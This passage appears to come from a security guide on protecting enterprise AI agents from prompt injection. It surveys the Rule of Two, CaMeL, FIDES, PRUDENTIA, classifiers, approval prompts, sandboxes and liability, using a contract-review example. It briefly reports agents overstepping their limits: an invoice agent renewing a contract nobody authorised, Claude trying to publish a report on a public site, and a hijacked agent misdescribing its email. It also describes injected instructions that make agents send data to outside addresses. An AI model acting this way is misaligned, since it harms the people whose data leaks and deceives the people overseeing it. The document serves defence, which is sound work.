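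Permissions can also expire. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person who requested the work. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. A stolen credential soon stops working, but expiry doesn't stop an injected instruction, which takes effect during the task while the credentials are still valid.

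Even with narrow access, an agent can also take actions that nobody asked it to take. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, so every system would allow the payment. But nobody gave the agent authority to enter a new contract, and OpenAI recommends requiring approval from outside the agent for such a commitment.

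### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits how capabilities combine. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also includes changes inside the company, such as a deleted folder. If a task needs all three properties, the rule requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

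The Norvane review needs all three, so the company would have to give something up:

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Compare spending with the contract and email the result | The news, and any file an outsider wrote |
| B | Search the web and send her a news summary | The comparison |
| C | Read everything and draft the memo | The automatic update and email |

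The manager could also split the review into two sessions. The first searches the web with only the supplier's name and summarizes the news, and the second reads the contract, updates the spreadsheet and sends the memo. But the summary can carry an injected instruction into the second session, just as a subagent's report can. She would have to check the summary first, or the harness could attach it to the memo without showing it to the model in the second session.

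Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of an attack, such as misinformation in an answer. An attack that made a chat answer report half of Norvane's actual spending might count as less serious, even though the finance director could renew the contract because of the false figure. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything

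CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the agent all three properties but keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as a version of Willison's *Dual LLM* pattern, which divides the work between two models. For the Norvane review it works like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the manager's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole task as a Python program. It hasn't seen any web page or file.
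2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. When the program needs to extract or summarise text, it calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies.

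A simplified program might be:

```python
news = web_search("Norvane Packaging news")
contract = find_contract("Norvane Packaging")
spending = read_spending("Norvane Packaging", 2025)
director = find_address("finance director")
terms = quarantined("Find the cap and end date", contract)
update_renewal_row("Norvane Packaging", terms, spending)
memo = quarantined("Write a memo", news, terms, spending)
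create_file("Norvane memo", memo)
send_email(director, memo)
```

Suppose the competitor's page contains an instruction to send the contract terms to an outside address. The quarantined model reads this instruction in `news` while writing the memo, but even if it follows the instruction, it can't send anything. The program sends only one email, to an address from the staff directory. The property that only trusted information determines the possible calls is called *control-flow integrity*.

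The labels are necessary when the recipient comes from untrusted text. If the manager asks the agent to send the memo to "the auditor who emailed me yesterday", the program has to take the address from her mailbox. An attacker who also wrote to her might get his own address chosen without adding any call to the plan. The interpreter then blocks the email because the address doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the contract. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that these checks stop.

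CaMeL makes the assistant less flexible. After finding news of a new owner, it looks up the change-of-ownership clause only if the program already contains that step or branch. It can't carry out a request such as "do what the legal department's email asks", because the email would have to determine the plan. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee a correct memo, because the quarantined model may still repeat a false report from the competitor's page or halve a figure.

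### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own design with CaMeL on all 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, while the *SecureClaw* design completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable".

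Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five newer models on 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL, so they had little reason to exaggerate the loss. The loss could be larger in a company, because they tested CaMeL without any policies on where data may flow. They also had to add the output format to every tool's description, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any output.

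The manager needs an hour to redo a failed review, so a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the success rate adds an average of about eight minutes per review. She may accept the extra time for contracts but not for questions about opening hours.

Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent controls a screen, because the program has to allow for every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 desktop tasks cost $5.40 in total and that the planning model accounted for most of the tokens. Adding one redundant check raised the total to $11.57.

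CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the lead agent followed their plans, but the lead agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email.

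One solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In 949 attack cases per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without either defense, so for that model the test shows only the drawbacks of the protection. Attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might succeed more often than these fixed ones.

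### Information-flow control

Labels can also protect an agent that decides step by step. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe such a system, FIDES. Each piece of data has an *integrity* label, trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, the set of people who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them. For the memo,

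readers(memo) = readers(news) ∩ readers(contract) ∩ readers(invoices).

A memo that draws on the news, a contract and invoices can go only to people who may read all three. Anyone may read the news. If the manager, the finance director and the legal department may read the contract, and the manager, the finance director and the accounts team may read the invoices, then only the manager and the finance director may receive the memo. The memo is also untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, as one is here.

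The harness can block any call that changes something unless trusted information led to it, and any message unless all its recipients are permitted to read its contents. The second rule would keep the contract terms from the competitor even if the first failed.

Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables and uses a quarantined model to process it. But its planner may open a variable and read the text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the harness blocks later state changes that require a trusted context. The planner can also send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the news reports a new owner. A "yes" or "no" leaves almost no room for an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer and look up the ownership clause. A false article could still produce the wrong answer.

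Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without using such restricted answers. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
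| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, the ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. With checks, neither agent carried out any, by the researchers' own count. AgentDojo's scoring programs counted a few successes, which the team attributed to scoring errors, actions the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text. Attacks that alter text matter for office work, since Måløy produced a memo with altered figures using Copilot for Word.

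The policy was supposed to block some of the lost tasks, such as reading a bill from a file and paying it as the file instructs. Better models reduce the remaining loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The labels were also easier to assign than they would be in a company. The team marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. A company that trusts everything in its document store will also trust files that outsiders wrote, such as Norvane's draft renewal.

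PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, gives the planner the policies in advance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that PRUDENTIA with o3-mini completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

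PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to *endorse* a text. If an email lists ten things to do, she can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This saves time but makes everything in the email trusted, including any instructions she can't see. To reveal those, the harness would have to show her the plain text that the model reads.

### Training and filters

CaMeL and FIDES require a different harness, but other defences work with an existing one. Developers train models to resist injected instructions and add *classifiers*, which are models that label inputs or actions as safe or suspicious. An input classifier looks for instructions in web pages and emails. An action classifier compares a proposed tool call with the user's request, so it may also catch mistakes unrelated to an attack.

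A classifier that mistakes harmless text for an attack can disrupt a task more than the attack would. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack. Adding an injection detector lowered this to 32.0%. Marking untrusted text so that the model could recognise it (*spotlighting*) raised it to 66.2%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode for a programming agent that checks tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. A classifier then reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing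 site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves and the test provides little evidence about auto mode's filters. The test is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review.

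Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or about two successes a year at the 500 annual attacks assumed earlier. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research built attacks to get past the action classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

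Kolluri and colleagues note that attackers have broken many trained and filter-based defences by adapting to them. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers don't eliminate risk and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. It mainly argues that auto mode should be compared with what users do when the software asks them for permission.

### How carefully do people approve?

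Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

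Anthropic sells the classifier. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a manager may check an email to her finance director more closely than they checked the prompts. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a long series of similar prompts provides little protection.

For the Norvane review, the number of prompts depends on which calls require approval:

| The harness asks before | Prompts for one review | Prompts for 40 reviews | What happens without a question |
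|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 7 | 280 | Nothing |
| Every state change | 3 | 120 | Searches and reads |
| Every email | 1 | 40 | Also spreadsheet edits and new files |

At 15 seconds each, 280 approval prompts take the manager 70 minutes. Prompting her only for emails reduces this to 40 prompts and ten minutes. If she does all 40 reviews in one session, 230 of the 280 prompts come after the fiftieth, when the testers noticed almost nothing. With only the email prompts, she never reaches that point. The harness can compare the spreadsheet before and after each edit, so she doesn't need to approve every cell.

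If a harness asks the user for approval only before the agent sends an email, data can still leave by other routes, such as web addresses and saved files. A harness that asks only about outgoing actions has to treat these as outgoing too, or block web addresses and links that the agent has composed itself. OpenAI also points out that approval before sending doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data.

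What the approval prompt shows also matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, not because they had spotted a danger, but they had evidently read it. A useful preview for the Norvane email would show the full address, the memo and the changed spreadsheet cells together. The harness should take these from the actual tool call, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may describe the email misleadingly.

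### Sandboxes, logs and undo

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The program that adds up Norvane's invoices doesn't need the internet, so the harness can block all its connections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The company should also test the block, because a similar block in Microsoft's code environment failed to stop a ReLeak attack. The sandbox also doesn't restrict the email connector, which acts outside it.

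How much the company can reverse afterwards depends on the action:

| What happened | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed a spreadsheet row | Restore the earlier values | Copies of the wrong figure in other files |
| It saved a memo | Delete the file | Copies that colleagues have opened |
| It sent an email that the server is still holding | Cancel it | Nothing outside the company |
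| The email arrived | Send a correction | The recipient's copy, and any decision based on it |
| It put contract terms in a web address | None | The attacker's copy |

Version history works well for the first row if the manager restores only the affected cells. Restoring the whole workbook also removes her colleagues' later edits. In either case, someone has to notice the error while the old version still exists.

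*Delayed sending* moves an email from the fourth row of the table to the third for a few minutes. If the mail server holds the memo for ten minutes, the harness can finish comparing the spreadsheet versions and cancel the email if Norvane Logistics' row has changed. The finance director will hardly mind the delay, but it only helps if a person or program checks something in the meantime.

Stopping an agent has to stop the work it has already started. When an agent is suspended, OpenAI advises ending its tasks and sessions, blocking the issue of new credentials, and informing the systems it was using.

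The company needs logs to find out which actions to reverse, although logs don't prevent any damage. OpenAI recommends records that connect the person who requested the work with the agent, the task, the action and its effect. The agent shouldn't be able to change these records. They may contain contract terms and email text, so access to them should also be limited.

### Who is responsible?

According to OpenAI, the person or organisation that deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". A provider that runs the platform is responsible for securing the service, keeping each customer's data separate and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer decides who may use the agent, what it can access, how much authority it has, and when a person must approve an action.

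Under this division, the manager's company is responsible for an agent that it allowed to email outsiders without approval. The provider is responsible if a fault in the platform lets another customer read the Norvane contract. Responsibility for an attack like EchoLeak is harder to assign, because the attack combined a flaw in the provider's product with access that the customer had granted.

The guide is security advice from a company that sells agents and has an interest in holding customers responsible for the outcome. It doesn't replace the law or the company's contract with the customer. Technical standards for establishing who authorised an agent are also unfinished. One proposal the guide cites, on authentication and authorization for agents, is still an individual draft, not an internet standard.

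The company also has to decide which of its staff is responsible for what an agent does. Microsoft's Autopilot requires a named person for each agent, but an agent with delegated access sends the Norvane memo from the manager's address, perhaps before she has seen it. Before the first review, the company should make the manager, the administrator who connected her mailbox or someone else responsible for that email, and give that person access to the logs and the authority to stop the agent.
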